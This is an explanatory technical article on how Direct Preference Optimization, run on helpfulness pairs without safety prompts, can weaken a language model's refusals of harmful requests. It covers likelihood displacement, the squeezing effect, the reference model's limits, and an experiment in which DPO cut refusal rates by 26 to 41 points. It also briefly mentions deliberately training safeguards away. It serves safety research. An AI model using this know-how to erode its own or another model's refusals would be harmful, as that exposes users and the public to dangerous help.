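# Loss of Safety Behaviour After DPO Fine-Tuning Without Safety Prompts

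## What is a DPO stage, and where do a model's refusals come from?

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) fine-tunes a language model on preference pairs. Each pair consists of a prompt and two answers, one labelled chosen and the other rejected. Training raises the probability that the model gives to the chosen answer relative to the rejected one. Rafailov and colleagues introduced DPO in 2023 as a simpler alternative to reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers first train a separate model to score answers and then train the language model to produce answers that score highly.

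DPO usually comes late in training, when the model can already follow instructions and declines at least some harmful requests. The preference pairs used in DPO often concern topics other than safety, such as helpfulness, mathematics or prose style. After training on them, a model may answer harmful requests that it declined before, and the metrics developers watch during training may not show the change.

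### The order of training

Developers turn a language model into an assistant in stages, and each stage changes the weights from the previous one. Few developers publish what goes into every stage, but *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) does so for a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory. The family's Instruct model, which is meant for ordinary chat, is a convenient example.

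In pretraining, the first stage, a model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in text such as web pages, scientific papers and code. Olmo 3 was trained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens in its main pretraining phase, then on 150 to 200 billion more in two shorter phases. A pretrained model can continue almost any text, but it has no consistent tendency to answer questions or to decline them.

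Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) teaches the first of those habits and usually the second. It trains the model on prompts with finished answers, raising the probability of each answer token by token. DPO comes next and uses two answers per prompt. Some recipes end with DPO, but others, including Olmo 3's, add reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model writes its own answers and a program or another model scores them.

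The prompts and the share of them that are safety prompts differ from stage to stage. A safety prompt here means a harmful request or a harmless request that resembles one.

| Stage of Olmo 3 Instruct | What the model sees | Prompts | Safety prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | A prompt and one answer to imitate | 2,152,112 | 110,295 (5.1%) |
| DPO | A prompt, a chosen answer and a rejected one | 259,922 | 26,671 (10.3%) |
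| RL | A prompt, then a score for the model's own answer | 171,950 | No safety category |

The model was trained on slightly more safety data than the table shows, because its SFT stage started from the SFT checkpoint (the weights saved at one point in training) of a sibling reasoning model. That checkpoint had already been trained on about 90,000 safety prompts.

Olmo 3 therefore includes safety prompts in both SFT and DPO. A team that takes somebody else's SFT checkpoint and runs DPO on a public set of helpfulness pairs may have few or no safety prompts in its DPO data. Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) studied such a pipeline in *Similar Models Learn Differently*. Its 100,000 SFT examples included some safety data, and its 60,000 DPO pairs came from UltraFeedback, a widely used public collection whose pairs reward helpfulness.

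### Two kinds of pair

An ordinary pair might start with a request to explain compound interest to a teenager. The chosen answer works through a small example and gets the arithmetic right. The rejected answer is vague or makes a small arithmetic mistake.

At this scale, a person rarely decides which answer is chosen and which is rejected. For *Tülu 3*, an earlier open recipe from the same institute, Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) drew four models at random for each prompt, collected an answer from each and had GPT-4o rate the answers from 1 to 5 on helpfulness, instruction-following, honesty and truthfulness. The answer with the highest mean rating became the chosen one, and they picked the rejected one at random from those that scored lower. Ettinger and colleagues did not use a judge for a large part of their data. They took the chosen answer from a large model (Qwen3 32B) and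 the rejected answer from a much smaller one of the same family (Qwen3 0.6B), on the theory that the difference in quality between the two answers matters more than the quality of either.

A safety pair consists of a harmful request, such as one for help stalking a former partner, and two answers. The chosen answer is a refusal, which may include a reason or an offer of something harmless, while the rejected answer provides the requested help. The *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026), which describes a small language model, uses the SFT model's own reply as the rejected answer and a refusal as the chosen one.

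A harmful request in a preference set does not always yield a safety pair. None of the four scales in Tülu 3 measures harmlessness, so a refusal can be preferred only for its helpfulness or honesty. The rule that prefers the large model's answer to the small model's has a similar gap, because the pair teaches refusal only where the large model declined and the small one either did not or declined less well. The 26,671 safety prompts in the table are best read as an upper limit on the number of pairs that train the model towards safe behaviour. Some of them are harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, and the right answer to those is to help.

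### Log-probability and the reference model

DPO never judges an answer as good or bad in itself. It works with the probability that the model would write exactly that text. A language model gives a probability to each possible next token, and the probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Take an answer of three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9. The product is 0.36. For an answer of several hundred tokens the product is far too small to handle comfortably, so researchers take logarithms, which turn the product into a sum:

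log 0.5 + log 0.8 + log 0.9 ≈ −0.69 − 0.22 − 0.11 ≈ −1.02

This sum is the log-probability of the answer. It is never above zero, and values closer to zero mean the answer is more likely. A 200-token paragraph in which each token has probability 0.8 has a log-probability of about −45, which is ordinary.

Raw log-probabilities are higher for short answers and common phrasings, regardless of quality, so DPO measures how much each answer's log-probability has changed from that under a reference model. This is a frozen copy of the model made before training starts, normally the SFT checkpoint. An answer with a log-probability of −45 under the reference model and −43 under the model in training has gained 2. DPO subtracts the rejected answer's gain from the chosen answer's gain and scales the difference by a setting called beta (β). The loss falls as this difference grows, so it can fall even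 when both answers become less likely, provided that the rejected one loses more log-probability.

The reference model is a complete copy of a model that refuses harmful requests, but training uses it only to compute log-probabilities for the answers in the preference pairs. If no pair contains a harmful request, the log-probability that the reference model gives to a refusal of such a request never enters the calculation, so the reference model does not safeguard those refusals.

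### Refusals and where they come from

A refusal is an answer that declines to do what the prompt asks. Evaluators report a model's refusal rate, which is the share of prompts in a stated set that it declines. A high rate is good when the prompts ask for help with a poisoning, but it is a fault, called over-refusal, when they are harmless questions such as how to kill a stuck process on a computer.

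A fall in refusals is not by itself a bad sign, because a model can stop refusing benign requests while still refusing harmful ones. *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages* (2026), a case study of Hausa, describes a model that refused 40.5% of benign prompts after SFT on one set of examples. A DPO stage, also part of this safety project, reduced this to 11%, and the model still refused every harmful prompt in the test. However, the quality of the Hausa fell, with about 94 to 95% of the refusals after DPO rated as low quality. The paper attributes this to the DPO objective, which rewards one answer's advantage over another but does not reward fluency.

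Most refusals in current open recipes come from SFT examples, which pair harmful requests with refusals for the model to imitate. Lambert and colleagues retrained their 8-billion-parameter SFT model without these examples, and its average score on six safety tests fell from 93.1 to 74.7. Most other skills barely changed, and mathematics rose by about a point. They conclude that safety data are "generally orthogonal" to the rest. Tests of knowledge, reasoning or coding are therefore a poor way to detect a loss of safety at the SFT stage.

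The same experiment shows that SFT safety data are not the only source of refusals, since the model still scored 74.7 on safety without them. Part of that score may come from the other SFT answers, many of which were written by GPT-4-class models that routinely decline some requests. This is a guess, because the experiment did not trace where the remaining score came from. Ordinary chat data can also slightly lower the safety score, which rose from 93.1 to 95.2 when real user conversations were removed from the SFT mix.

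Not all developers use SFT to teach safe behaviour. *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026) describes a common alternative in which SFT teaches general instruction-following and a later preference stage adds the safe behaviour. Either approach can cause over-refusal, so developers usually include harmless prompts that look harmful, paired with helpful answers. Lambert and colleagues report that such contrastive prompts helped keep their model from refusing safe requests.

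When a model learns to refuse during SFT, later training can weaken those refusals. DPO adjusts the same weights that produce them, and the SFT examples are no longer part of training.

### The problem, stated exactly

Suppose a team has an SFT checkpoint that refuses harmful requests at a satisfactory rate. The team wants better answers, so it runs DPO on pairs about helpfulness, mathematics or style, and the helpfulness scores rise. The team does not test the new checkpoint on harmful requests, because the old checkpoint had passed and nothing in the project was about safety. It therefore releases the model without knowing its refusal rate.

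Safety erosion is the measured weakening of safe behaviour from the checkpoint before a training stage to the checkpoint after it. For refusals, Lu and colleagues write it as a simple difference. Take a fixed set of harmful prompts, and let R be the share of them that the model refuses:

erosion = R(SFT checkpoint) − R(checkpoint after DPO)

A positive value means that the model refuses less than it did before DPO. In their main experiment, on a model of about one billion parameters, the version whose pretraining ended with ordinary web text had its refusal rate fall by 32.2 percentage points, averaged over three sets of harmful requests. They describe the drop as a side effect, since neither the preference pairs nor the loss function targeted safety.

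The change in refusal rate from before to after DPO is more informative than the final rate alone. Suppose two models both refuse 70% of harmful requests after DPO, but one refused 95% before it and the other 72%. The first has a serious problem in its DPO stage, while the second's problem is mostly in its SFT stage, so changing the second model's preference data would be the wrong place to start.

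Refusal rate is the easiest measure of safety erosion to take, but it should not be the only one used. A model can fail to refuse and still give a criminal nothing useful, and it can refuse more harmful prompts because it refuses more prompts of every kind. Lu and colleagues found something similar. The version of their model that kept more of its refusals through DPO also refused more harmless prompts, and a classifier that checked the answers for actual harm found at most a weak difference between the two versions.

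### Too few safety pairs, bad safety pairs, and sabotage

Three situations can leave a model less safe after preference training than its developers want, and discussions of DPO sometimes fail to distinguish them.

- **Too few safety pairs.** The preference data contain no harmful requests, or hardly any, and the refusals weaken as a by-product of training on other things. This is the subject here.
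- **Safety pairs that train badly.** The data do contain harmful requests with refusals as chosen answers, but the training leaves the model's behaviour unchanged or makes it worse in some other way.
- **Deliberate removal of safeguards.** Somebody trains the model to comply, for instance on pairs in which the harmful answer is the chosen one. A large literature deals with such attacks and with defences against them. Lu and colleagues set their own question apart from it, as one about standard and benign post-training, and the same line holds here.

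A team cannot fix a shortage of safety pairs by adding just any refusals to the data. The *Index SLM Technical Report* compares two sources of chosen refusals for a DPO set of over 100,000 pairs that also covered writing and instruction-following. People wrote one set of refusals, and the SFT model wrote the other under a system prompt (a standing instruction placed before the conversation) that told it to refuse. The human refusals had high perplexity under the SFT model, meaning that the model assigned their wording a very low probability. Training on them inflated the refusal rate and made the model forget other things it had learned. Training on the self-written refusals taught the model to decline unsafe requests without either effect, and the developers kept those.

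*When Safety Becomes An Outlier* makes the related criticism that many pipelines build safety pairs without checking whether the chosen refusal is natural for the model or fits the request, and so reinforce a stock refusal that the model has only a shallow tendency to give. The paper proposes scoring candidate answers for both helpfulness and harm when building the pairs, so that a safe, informative answer ranks above a curt refusal.

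*Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026), a report on a small Brazilian-Portuguese model, describes three failed attempts to use DPO to stop the model from complying with harmful requests. The first used pairs from an existing dataset, the second used pairs that the model had generated itself, and the third used about 28,400 pairs from third parties. In one attempt, the training curves showed the model preferring the chosen answer in nearly every pair, by a wide margin, but the answers it generated did not change, even for prompts from its own training set. The curves measured the gap between the log-probabilities of two fixed texts, and that gap can widen without the refusal becoming the model's most likely output.

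## Why can DPO make the chosen answer less likely?

Many research groups have reported DPO runs in which the loss improved while the chosen answers became less likely. Whether this is harmful depends on which answers become more likely instead.

### From a reward to a loss

DPO starts from the usual objective of reinforcement learning from human feedback. A reward function r(x, y) scores an answer y to a prompt x, and the aim is to find the model π that maximises

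average reward − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here π_ref is the reference model. The KL divergence measures how far π has moved from it. It is the average of log π(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x) over answers sampled from π. A larger β penalises that movement more heavily.

This problem has a known solution, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, took as their starting point. For a given reward, the best model is

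π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) × exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

In words, the best model keeps the reference model's probabilities but multiplies up those of high-reward answers. Z(x) is the constant that makes the probabilities for prompt x sum to one. Nobody can compute it cheaply, since it is a sum over every possible answer. Rafailov and colleagues therefore rearranged the formula to give the reward:

r(x, y) = β log [π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] + β log Z(x)

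They combined this with the Bradley-Terry model of preferences, in which the probability that a person prefers answer 1 to answer 2 is σ(r₁ − r₂). The function σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^−t) turns any number into a probability. Both answers share a prompt, so they share Z(x), and the subtraction removes it. With y⁺ for the chosen answer and y⁻ for the rejected one, the loss for one pair is

DPO loss = −log σ(m), where m = β × [(log π(y⁺|x) − log π_ref(y⁺|x)) − (log π(y⁻|x) − log π_ref(y⁻|x))]

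The quantity m is the margin, and it needs only four log-probabilities.

The KL penalty in DPO's objective covers every answer the model might give to a prompt, but the loss contains only two of them. Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, prove that the same loss also follows from a weaker objective, whose penalty covers only the answers in the data. Suppose that for each answer in the data, some answer outside the data has at least as high a reward. The best model under the weaker objective then gives every answer in the data, including the chosen ones, at most 1/e (about 37%) of its probability under the reference model. The researchers consider this condition mild because two answers are a tiny part of all possible answers. The theorem describes the best solution to the objective, and a real training run may stop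 well before reaching it. But it shows that a drop in the chosen answer's probability is consistent with the mathematics of DPO and need not indicate a bug.

### Two models with the same loss

In this example, both answers in a pair are 50 tokens long and have a log-probability of −50 under the reference model, and β is 0.1. The table compares the model at the start of training with two models that training might produce. The last two columns show the effect of adding a cross-entropy term to the loss.

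| | Chosen | Rejected | DPO loss | Cross-entropy term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | −50 | −50 | 0.693 | 0.20 | 0.893 |
| Model A | −60 | −90 | 0.049 | 0.24 | 0.289 |
| Model B | −20 | −50 | 0.049 | 0.08 | 0.129 |

Compared with the reference model, model A's log-probability is 10 lower for the chosen answer and 40 lower for the rejected answer. Model B's is 30 higher for the chosen answer and unchanged for the rejected answer. The difference is 30 in both cases, so with β = 0.1 the margin is 3 and the loss is −log σ(3) ≈ 0.049. Yet model A is about 22,000 times less likely than the reference model to write the chosen answer, while model B is far more likely to write it.

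Adding the same constant to the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected answers leaves the DPO loss unchanged. Guo, Li and Chen (2025) call this property likelihood underdetermination in *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types*. They show that the loss splits into a term that raises or lowers the probability of individual answers according to preference, and a regulariser that compares pairs of answers and should keep the model near the reference model. They trace the underdetermination to the regulariser. If it covers all possible answers to a prompt, it fixes how far each probability may move relative to the others. Standard DPO computes it only on the labelled pairs, where it depends only on the gap between the two log-probabilities.

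The gradient shows what happens during training. For one pair it is

∇(DPO loss) = −β × σ(−m) × [∇log π(y⁺|x) − ∇log π(y⁻|x)]

Training moves the weights against the gradient, which pushes the chosen answer's probability up and the rejected one's down with equal coefficients. The factor σ(−m) sets the strength of this push. It is 0.5 at the start, close to 1 when the model has the order badly wrong, and only 0.047 for models A and B. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this factor could cause the language model to degenerate. However, Guo and colleagues point out that the factor makes the training signal weak once the gap is wide, however probable the two answers are, so it does little to raise the probability of a chosen answer that has become less likely.

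The DPO gradient gives the chosen and rejected answers equal coefficients, but the effects on their probabilities may not be equal. Both probabilities depend on the same weights, so an update that makes the rejected answer less likely can also make the chosen answer less likely.

### The missing cross-entropy term

SFT has no such ambiguity. Its loss for an answer is

SFT loss = −log π(y⁺|x)

which is the cross-entropy summed over the answer's tokens. It would be 60 for model A and 20 for model B, and the only way to reduce it is to make the answer more likely.

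The name "cross-entropy" can be confusing, because Rafailov and colleagues correctly describe the DPO loss as a binary cross-entropy. Their cross-entropy is about which of two answers a person would prefer. DPO lacks the token-level cross-entropy term, which rewards a high probability for the chosen answer itself.

Developers can add a cross-entropy term on the chosen answer to the DPO loss. The table gives this term a weight of 0.2 and averages the cross-entropy over the 50 tokens, which adds 0.2 × 60/50 = 0.24 to model A's loss and 0.2 × 20/50 = 0.08 to model B's. The two models have the same DPO loss, so model B now has the lower total. At the start of training the extra term has little effect, because it adds 0.004 to a coefficient of 0.05 on the chosen answer. By the time the margin reaches 3, the DPO coefficient has shrunk to about 0.0047, and the same 0.004 nearly doubles the upward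 pull on the chosen answer's probability.

Shi, Land and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, list Llama 3.1 and Nvidia's Nemotron among the models trained with a term of this kind. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) used such a term in its runs and reports that the fall in the likelihood of chosen answers was largely absent, but it did not run the same objective without the term for comparison.

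The cross-entropy term applies only to the chosen answers in the data. If the pairs are about compound interest, the term trains the model to explain compound interest, but it includes no refusals of harmful requests. Adding it therefore does not make up for missing safety prompts.

### Preferring "No" to "Never"

In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) introduced the term "likelihood displacement" for cases where the average log-probability of chosen answers falls while the preference loss improves. The probabilities of all possible answers sum to one, so when the chosen answer becomes less likely, other answers must become more likely. Razin et al. call the displacement benign if these answers are about as good as the chosen one, and catastrophic if they are much worse, for instance opposite in meaning.

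Earlier papers attributed displacement to limited model capacity, interference between many training examples or tokens, or the SFT stage before DPO. Razin and colleagues tested whether it could occur without any of these complications. They used prompts that ask the model whether it agrees with a statement, with a single token as the answer. After a short SFT stage on the preferred tokens, they ran DPO on one randomly selected prompt. The table gives the largest fall in the chosen token's probability during training, averaged over ten runs with different prompts.

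| Model | Preference | Probability of the chosen token | Notable tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes over No | 0.96 → 0.27 | Other spellings of Yes |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | Yes; another spelling of No |
| Gemma-2B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.77 | Other spellings of Yes |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | Yes, Yeah; other spellings of No |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.03 | Other spellings of Yes |
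| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | Maybe, No, Never; other spellings of Sure |

A larger fall in the chosen answer's probability does not always do more harm. Llama's "Yes" lost almost all its probability, but the notable gains went to variants that differ only in capitals or a leading space. "Sure" lost less, but some of its probability went to "No". The harmful cases are those in which the chosen and rejected tokens mean nearly the same thing. Results were similar for base models without the SFT stage and for IPO, a related preference loss, so neither the SFT stage nor the exact form of the DPO loss can be the whole cause.

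DPO can make the chosen answer less likely because of how a model scores tokens. At each position, the network produces a list of numbers called a hidden embedding, and every token in the vocabulary has its own list, called its unembedding. A token's score is the inner product of the two lists, calculated by multiplying them entry by entry and adding up the results. Training the model to favour "No" over "Never" moves the hidden embedding in the direction of the unembedding of "No" minus that of "Never". Whatever the two unembeddings have in common cancels in that subtraction, including much of what makes both tokens negative.

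An invented example shows the effect. Each word is represented by two numbers, the first for how negative it is and the second for how plain it is. "No", the chosen answer, is (2, 1), "Never", the rejected answer, is (3, −1), and "Yes" is (−2, 1). The direction "No" minus "Never" is (−1, 2). Moving the hidden embedding one step in that direction leaves the score of "No" unchanged, lowers that of "Never" by 5 and raises that of "Yes" by 4. If the model began with 85% on "No", 10% on "Yes" and 5% on "Never", it now has about 13% on "No" and 87% on "Yes". The gap between the scores of "No" and "Never" has widened, as DPO is designed to do, but the model now usually answers "Yes".

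### Embedding similarity and the CHES score

For answers longer than one token, Razin and colleagues show that the hidden embeddings also matter. Training against the rejected answer lowers the chosen answer's probability more when the two produce similar hidden embeddings. Training towards each token of the chosen answer tends to raise the probability of its other tokens, which counteracts this fall. Razin and colleagues compare the two effects with their centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. Each answer is represented by the sum of the hidden embeddings from which the model predicts its tokens. The score is the inner product of the two sums minus the squared length of the chosen answer's sum. A higher score means more similar answers and, according to the theory, a larger fall in the chosen answer's probability.

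The derivation assumes that training can adjust each hidden embedding freely, and it describes only the change at a single instant. Razin and colleagues therefore tested the CHES score on real preference data. They ranked the pairs in UltraFeedback by score, took groups of 512 pairs from five points between the lowest and highest scores, and ran DPO on each group separately. In all the models tested, ranking the groups by score gave the same order as ranking them by displacement. The chosen answers became much less likely in the highest-scoring groups and more likely in the lowest-scoring groups. Two simpler measures, the number of edits needed to turn one answer into the other and the similarity of their last hidden embeddings, did not predict the drops in likelihood.

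The score partly reflects length. In high-scoring pairs, the rejected answer is often longer than the chosen one, because nearly all inner products between hidden embeddings in current models are positive and a longer answer adds more of them. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) describes the finding only as a sign that similar pairs might contribute more than others.

The rises in the lowest-scoring groups also count against the stronger claim that DPO inevitably makes the chosen answer less likely. *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026), a thesis, relays an argument for this claim based on the fact that the average change in log-probability, over answers sampled from the reference model, is the negative of a KL divergence and so cannot be positive. But that average can fall even when the chosen answers become more likely,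 as they did in those groups.

### A refusal experiment that backfired

Two polite refusals of the same request are about as similar as "No" and "Never". Razin and colleagues tested whether DPO on pairs of similar refusals could make models refuse less often. They used Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which already refused most harmful requests.

Razin and colleagues took their prompts from SORRY-Bench, a collection of unsafe requests, and trained on 85% of them, keeping the rest for testing. Each model wrote two answers to every prompt, so the pairs were on-policy, meaning they came from the model being trained. A judge model labelled each answer as a refusal or a non-refusal. If only one answer was a refusal, it became the chosen answer; otherwise, a separate reward model picked the chosen answer. Picking at random instead of using the reward model gave similar results.

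Because the models were already fairly safe, both answers were refusals for over 70% of the prompts. Most pairs thus asked the model to prefer one refusal to another. After DPO, the refusal rates on the training prompts were much lower:

| Model | Before DPO | After DPO | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B-IT | 80.5% | 54.8% | −25.7 points |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 74.4% | 33.4% | −41.0 points |

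The rates fell by similar amounts on the held-back prompts. The log-probability of the chosen refusals fell too, and the models complied with some requests that they had refused twice before training. Nothing in the data rewarded helpfulness at the expense of safety. Razin and colleagues also trained on the pairs of two refusals alone, and then on the pairs of two non-refusals alone, and refusals dropped in both cases. (Adding a cross-entropy term or filtering out the most similar pairs prevented the drop.)

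Every pair in this experiment had a safety prompt. The result therefore shows that DPO without a cross-entropy term in the loss can damage refusals even when the training data include them. The experiment did not test training data without safety prompts. In a run on helpfulness pairs, any damage to refusals must come from changes that training on other prompts makes to the shared weights.

DPO on safety pairs does not always make a model less safe. In *Suan*, Cherednichenko and Klypa (2026) applied SFT on general instructions to base models from eight families, then ran DPO on PKU-Safe-RLHF, an existing safety preference dataset. Across four collections of harmful requests, DPO was among the methods that produced the fewest unsafe answers, although over-refusal rose and answer quality fell. In their Gemma-2 run, the chosen answers also became much less likely. The likelihood of chosen answers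 can therefore fall whether the model becomes safer or less safe.

The difference most likely comes from the preference pairs. Razin and colleagues built theirs from the answers of models that already refused most requests, so many pairs contrasted one refusal with another. In a ready-made dataset, the contrasts don't depend on what the model being trained already refuses. None of these papers tests this explanation by swapping the two kinds of pair between the set-ups.

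### The squeezing effect

*Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* (Ren and Sutherland, 2024) explains displacement by tracking where probability goes when training pushes an answer down. A function called softmax turns the model's token scores into probabilities that sum to one. Lowering one token's score therefore frees probability, and most of it goes to the token that was already the most likely.

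Suppose that at some position the most likely token has a probability of 80%, a good alternative has 15%, another token has 4% and the rejected token has 1%. Training against the rejected token lowers its score and raises every other token's score in proportion to its own current probability. After one large step with a step size of 1, the most likely token has about 89% and the good alternative has 8.7%. The alternative has lost over 40% of its probability, even though the step targeted a different token. Ren and Sutherland call this the squeezing effect. It is strongest when the rejected token was already unlikely and when one token has most of the probability, as is common in pretrained models.

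DPO also raises the chosen answer's probability, which counteracts the squeeze. To see which effect is stronger, Ren and Sutherland trained small Pythia and Qwen models (0.4 to 2.8 billion parameters) on 5,000 pairs from either of two public preference sets. They tracked the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected answers, rephrasings of both, and unrelated texts. All of these fell during DPO, and the rephrasings of the chosen answer fell faster than the chosen answer itself because DPO's upward push on them was weaker.

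The missing probability had moved to tokens that were already the most likely. When Ren and Sutherland built a text by taking the most likely token at every position, its log-probability rose from −113 to −63 over eight passes through the data. Such a text may not be a good answer. They suggest that this concentration is why some models repeat phrases after long DPO training. Eight passes is a lot, and a run of one or two should shift less probability.

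They also tested the explanation by changing the SFT stage. If squeezing is worst for unlikely rejected answers, making those answers more likely before DPO should weaken it. They ran SFT on both the chosen and the rejected answers, and the likelihood of the other tracked answers then fell more slowly during DPO.

Squeezing and embedding similarity are different explanations, although *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) treats the squeezing effect and likelihood displacement as the same thing. Embedding similarity fits the SORRY-Bench result somewhat better, because refusals fell steeply even though the rejected answers came from the model itself, and Ren and Sutherland expect less squeezing in that case. Squeezing fits the common case of training on a public dataset, where other models wrote both answers and both may be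 unlikely under the model being trained.

### What later work adds

Work from 2025 and 2026 mostly supports the idea that the push against rejected answers is what makes the chosen answer less likely. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space* finds that this push makes the model's errors grow fastest in directions where the loss surface curves most steeply. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), which studies models that handle both images and text, traces the squeeze to pairs whose rejected answer is an "easy negative", one that the model already separates well from the chosen answer. The factor σ(−m) should remove the push from such pairs, but it often leaves a large and noisy one. The paper concludes that this unregulated push causes the problem, which is not inherent in preference training.

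Displacement is also uneven within an answer. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) attributes a significant part of it to a few outlier tokens whose likelihood drops sharply. A fall of 10 in the log-probability of a 50-token answer could therefore mean that every token became slightly less likely, or that one token went from a probability of 0.9 to 0.00004 while the others did not change. In the second case, the model would almost never generate that token, which in a refusal could be the first word.

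Removing the push against rejected answers altogether might reduce DPO's advantage over SFT on new kinds of prompt. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) separates this push from the pull towards chosen answers, and suggests that the push may contribute to that advantage.

### When displacement does no harm

Razin and colleagues infer that displacement is often benign on general chat data, because developers have used DPO successfully on such data for years. They say they do not claim that catastrophic displacement always occurs.

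Shi and colleagues provide more direct evidence. They trained models of 7 and 35 billion parameters with DPO and two related losses, varied the settings, and used a reward model to compare the answers with those of other chatbots. Neither a higher likelihood for the chosen answers nor a wider gap between chosen and rejected reliably led to better answers. Models with a slightly lower chosen likelihood tended to give more varied answers and handle new prompts better, while a higher likelihood was associated with better recall of facts. There are many good ways to explain compound interest, so little is lost if a model becomes less likely to write one particular version.

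A drop in the chosen answer's probability is more likely to do harm when a task has few right answers. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* cites several papers in which DPO made models worse at mathematics and reasoning, and points out that when a correct solution becomes less likely, few other correct solutions can gain the lost probability.

Shi and colleagues propose two signs that a falling likelihood has begun to hurt answer quality. One is that the model's probabilities over its ten most likely next tokens become more concentrated after a period of spreading out. The other is that those ten tokens together lose probability to the rest of the vocabulary, which makes the output more random. Both signs track general answer quality, but they can't be used to distinguish a reworded refusal from compliance, because a model can write either fluently and confidently.

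## What happens to refusals when no pair contains a harmful request?

If no preference pair contains a harmful request, the DPO loss does not depend on whether the model still refuses such requests. Training can therefore weaken refusals without increasing the loss, but only by changing weights that the model uses for both harmless and harmful prompts.

### What the loss depends on

The DPO loss depends on the model's weights only through the probabilities the model gives to the answers in the training pairs. If two models assign the same probability to each of those answers, they have the same DPO loss, even if one refuses 95% of harmful requests and the other refuses none.

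The same goes for the other figures that developers usually watch during a DPO run, such as the average margin, the share of pairs with a positive margin and the log-probability of the chosen answers. All of them are calculated from the pairs. A validation set from the same source as the training set doesn't help, because it has no harmful requests either.

A language model uses the same parameters for every prompt, so training on harmless prompts can also change its responses to harmful ones. The effect on refusals depends on how much the training carries over from one kind of prompt to the other. If the model were a lookup table with a separate entry for each prompt, training on harmless prompts would leave its responses to harmful ones unchanged.

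### The first-order effect on a refusal

Let x_h be a harmful request and r a refusal of it. One training step with learning rate η moves the weights by −η∇L, where L is the loss. If the step is small, then

change in log π(r|x_h) ≈ −η × ⟨∇log π(r|x_h), ∇L⟩

The angle brackets stand for an inner product, here taken over all the weights of the model. Putting in the DPO gradient for one pair gives

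change in log π(r|x_h) ≈ η × β × σ(−m) × [⟨∇log π(r|x_h), ∇log π(y⁺|x)⟩ − ⟨∇log π(r|x_h), ∇log π(y⁻|x)⟩]

Each inner product measures how much training towards one text also raises the probability of the other. The refusal becomes less likely if its inner product with the rejected answer is larger than its inner product with the chosen one.

The clearest case is a pair whose rejected answer is a needless refusal. Suppose a user asks how to kill a stuck computer process, and the chosen answer explains how while the rejected answer apologises and declines. Training makes that apology less likely, and the model uses nearly the same words to decline harmful requests. Helpfulness data is likely to include such pairs because a judge rating answers for helpfulness will give a needless refusal a lower score.

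In many pairs, both answers comply and differ only in quality. The two inner products may then be almost equal, and their difference could have either sign. The formula therefore does not imply that refusals must weaken, and some runs on harmless pairs could leave them unchanged or strengthen them.

If both answers in a pair begin with the same words, the gradients from those words cancel, so DPO does not directly train how the answer begins. A cross-entropy term uses only the chosen answer, so its gradient from those words does not cancel.

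### Why the reference model does not prevent this

DPO and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) share the same KL-penalised objective, so one might expect the reference model to preserve refusals under both.

In on-policy RLHF, the model generates answers to the training prompts, and the KL penalty is calculated on those answers. If an answer that was very unlikely under the reference model becomes likely during training, it will eventually be sampled and penalised. DPO samples nothing during training, so an answer that appears in no pair can gain probability without being directly penalised.

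In *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024) give an example with three possible answers. The reference model gives the first two a probability of 0.5 each and the third zero, and the only preference pair prefers the first answer to the second. Any model that never gives the second answer minimises the DPO loss, including one that gives the first with probability 0.1 and the third with probability 0.9. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the algorithm most often used for RLHF, cannot arrive at that model because its KL penalty would be infinite. Xu and colleagues also prove that every solution PPO can find minimises the DPO loss, but that some models that minimise the DPO loss are not solutions PPO can find.

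The example is idealised, because real language models never give an answer a probability of exactly zero. Xu and colleagues also trained small networks on a made-up task with eight prompts and eight answers. DPO raised the probability of one answer that the preference data did not cover from 0.11 to 0.23, while PPO kept such answers unlikely.

Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, state the difference in terms of coverage, meaning how well the reference model's answers represent those that a trained model might give. Their strongest condition, global coverage, requires a constant C such that

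π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ≤ C

for every possible model π, every answer y and every prompt x that can occur in training. If global coverage holds, DPO's shortfall from the best possible model is at most of the order of C × √ε, where ε is the error in the reward that DPO implicitly learns. If it fails, a model can fit that reward almost perfectly on the reference model's own answers and still be infinitely bad on the objective, because its KL divergence from the reference is infinite.

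An ordinary language model technically satisfies global coverage because it gives every text some probability, but C is then enormous. A single 200-token paragraph with a log-probability of −45 makes C at least e^45, or about 3 × 10^19, and a guarantee multiplied by a number that large is useless.

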